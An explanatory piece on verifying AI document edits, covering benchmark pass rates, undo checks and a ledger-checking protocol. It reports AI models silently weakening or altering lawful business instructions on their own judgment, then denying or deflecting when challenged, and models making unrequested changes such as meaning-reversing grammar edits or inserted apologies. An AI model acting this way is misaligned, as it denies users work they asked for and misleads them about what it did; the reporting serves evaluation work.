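An edited document can look right and still be wrong. For example, if a model types a bullet character at the start of each line, the result looks like a list, but Word won't treat it as one when the user adds an item. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a program to open each edited document in Word and read the properties of its objects, such as a paragraph's list level or a picture's shadow. An edit passes if the required properties match those in a reference document and specified parts of the document around the edit haven't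 changed.

WordEval has 546 cases with a single edit and 96 that combine several. Eight AI systems and three people attempted all of them. The table gives pass rates in percent for the people and five of the systems, including the best and the worst.

| System | Single edits | Combined edits | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 5) | 87.5 | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| People (average of three) | 85.2 | 69.4 | 82.8 |
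| Codex (GPT-5.6) | 67.6 | 61.5 | 66.7 |
| Kimi Code (K3) | 63.4 | 53.1 | 61.8 |
| OpenCode (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 57.9 | 49.0 | 56.5 |
| Mini Agent (MiniMax M3) | 47.3 | 29.2 | 44.5 |

Some of the low scores have little to do with editing. Gemini 3.8 Flash returned no document in 41.7% of cases, and those cases account for nearly all of its failures.

Opus 5 produced 59 documents that opened normally but contained a mistake. The mistake was an unrequested change or a change in the wrong place in only five of them. The most common problem was a wrong setting, such as the wrong style of shadow on a picture. An undo check would do little to catch these, because removing the shadow restores the picture whichever style the model chose. Unrequested or misplaced changes may be more common in real documents, since the ones in WordEval contain little besides what the edit requires.

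Park and colleagues also tested how well several ways of checking an edit agreed with the majority verdict of three human judges, using 258 documents edited by AI systems.

| Method | Bad edits accepted | Good edits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of Word objects | 5.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra as a judge | 12.1% | 12.0% |
| Similarity of page images (looser threshold) | 45.1% | 16.2% |
| Word's own comparison tool | 2.2% | 59.9% |

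The judge model is the most useful of these for an ordinary user because it doesn't need a reference document. It received the instruction, the original and the edited version, and tools for analysing documents. It accepted 88% of good edits and 12% of bad ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that an edit is right by about 7. That might not hold for a long ledger, since the test documents were simple.

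### What a direct check costs

The parser takes the most work in an undo check, but one parser can serve many edits. In DELEGATE-52, each parser covers about 41 pairs of instructions on average.

Someone has to define what each edit should produce before it can be checked directly. Wu and Wu had to specify, for every task, which evidence was authoritative, what had to change and what had to stay. Park and colleagues automated much of this work. Their software generates the starting document, runs the command in Word to make the reference, and writes the checks from the same specification, so testing another colour or chart style takes little extra work. Three annotators still reviewed every case. The method also works only for edits that ordinary software can make by itself. Word has a command for adding a column to a table but none for sorting expenses by purpose.

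Direct checks take less work to run because they don't need a return step, and they can locate a mistake after any edit. Laban and colleagues point out that their round-trip method can measure damage only after every second interaction. Someone checking a single edit also doesn't have to build a benchmark, because they know from the instruction what should change, and everything else should match the original.

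### Edits that can't be undone

Some requests have no inverse. After a model corrects the grammar in an essay, it could be told to restore the original only by an instruction that listed every mistake.

Users commonly ask models to correct or improve a text, and the models often do more than they were asked. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each essay came with expert feedback and the student's own revision. Three models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) revised the first drafts under five instructions, including one to correct only the grammar and another to make the minimum necessary edits.

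A student wrote that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is nearly the opposite and no longer supports the student's conclusion. The model kept that conclusion but added a condition to it.

When asked for minimal edits, the models increased the use of adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. The students' own revisions typically changed the use of each part of speech by less than 5%.

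The models' assignment was confusing because the expert feedback also covered claims and evidence, which a model can't fix by correcting grammar. That can't fully explain the changes, since the models shifted the emotional language even more without the feedback. Abdulhai and colleagues describe changed conclusions as frequent, but it's hard to say how often the meaning changed because their main measures, embeddings and word counts, also respond to changes in style.

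A direct check of a grammar edit can list every difference between the two versions and compare each one with the instruction. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) applies a similar rule to AI agents that start making changes when a developer has only asked a question. For each change, the judge must name the instruction that covers it or state that none does. A change without permission counts against the agent even if it is correct, small or obviously beneficial. Under this rule, swapping "drawbacks" and "benefits" would fail, because no grammatical error in the original sentence required it.

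### When the draft differs from the order

Models also alter instructions when they write something new. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful, clear business requests, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated or writing an HR policy. A model could object or suggest changes as long as it kept them separate from the draft. Weakening or altering the instructions without mentioning it counted as a *silent override*.

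Claude Opus 5.5 silently overrode 42.8% of the requests and Claude Fable 5.2 overrode 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, with Gemini 4 Neon the highest at 13.8%. The rates were highest in legal work, at 70.8% for the two Claude models and 19.9% for the rest. In HR, they were 66.7% and 5.1%.

AlShikh then challenged the Claude models about 65 of the overrides, over four turns each. The model admitted to substituting its own judgment in 75.4% of cases, and deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats in 20.0%. The admissions are weak evidence about why the overrides happened, since a model under pressure may simply agree with the user.

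Whether instruction inference would have caught these changes depends on the change and on how the user compares the original request with the inferred one. Suppose a manager writes, "Draft payment terms: invoices due in 15 days, 2% monthly late fee, no grace period." The model adds a 10-day grace period. A second model reads the draft and guesses that the request was, "Draft payment terms: invoices due in 15 days, 2% monthly late fee, 10-day grace period." A manager who read both requests would notice the changed term. But 14 of the 15 words match, so FLIP's word-overlap score is 0.93.

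A softer change would be harder to catch. If the draft says the customer "should aim to" pay within 15 days, the guessed request will probably still be for 15-day terms.

Additions are also hard for a round trip to catch, because any complete letter contains details that the request didn't mention. In *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), models wrote letters and announcements about staffing decisions, such as rehiring someone or closing a role. Of the 197 they delivered, 71 (36%) contained changes that the user hadn't requested. DeepSeek inserted apologies, self-blame or conciliatory language into 28 of its 44. A model that read such a letter might guess that the user had asked for an apology, but an extra detail in the guess wouldn't show that something was wrong.

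The payment terms are easier to check by looking up each of the request's terms in the draft. This catches the grace period at once, and the softened deadline too if the reader pays attention to the wording. To catch unwanted apologies, someone has to read the letter for anything the sender wouldn't want to say, and only the sender can fully judge that.

### A protocol for the ledger

The ledger split, in which a train ticket ended up under office supplies, is a good case for combining these methods. Suppose the ledger contains a $48 train ticket, $32 of printer ink, $250 for hiring a hall, $90 of catering and a $30 taxi ride, for a total of $450. A comment beside the taxi entry notes that the receipt is missing. After the model has split the ledger into one file per category, the user runs five checks:

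1. **Compare the totals.** The amounts in the new files should add up to $450. If the taxi is missing, they add up to $420.
2. **Match the entries.** A program looks for each original entry, by date, description and amount, and confirms that it appears exactly once. This also catches errors that cancel out in the total, such as $10 too much for the ink and $10 too little for the hall.
3. **Check the categories.** A model assigns each entry to a category without seeing which file it is in. A person then reviews any entry whose category doesn't match its file.
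4. **Undo the edit.** In a separate session, a model merges the files by date. The user compares the whole result with the original ledger, including the comments.
5. **Infer the request.** Another model receives only the new files and guesses what the user asked for.

The table shows which errors each check should catch. These are predictions from how the checks work, not test results. For the extra change, the model deletes the comment about the receipt.

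| Check | Lost entry | Altered amount | Wrong category | No edit at all | Unrequested extra change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Entries | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Categories | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Undo | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the comparison includes comments |
| Inferred request | No | No | No | Yes | No |

If the model makes no edit, the ledger is still a single file with the right total and every entry present once, but it fails the category check because the expenses aren't in separate files. The inferred request would probably be something like "List our expenses by date", which doesn't mention categories.

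Inferring the request adds nothing to the category check here, so a busy user could skip it. It is more useful when there are no totals or entries to check, as with a letter.

The undo check is the only one of the five that catches the deleted comment. A program could compare the comments directly, but only if someone thought to include that check beforehand. Comparing the whole ledger after the merge can reveal damage that nobody anticipated, such as a changed date format or a missing heading.

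The category check needs the most care because it depends on judgment. A different model from the one that split the ledger should do it. That model should use the organization's own list of accounts, since some non-profits would file a volunteer's train ticket under the event it was for rather than under travel. Someone who knows the accounts should also read a few entries where the two models agree.
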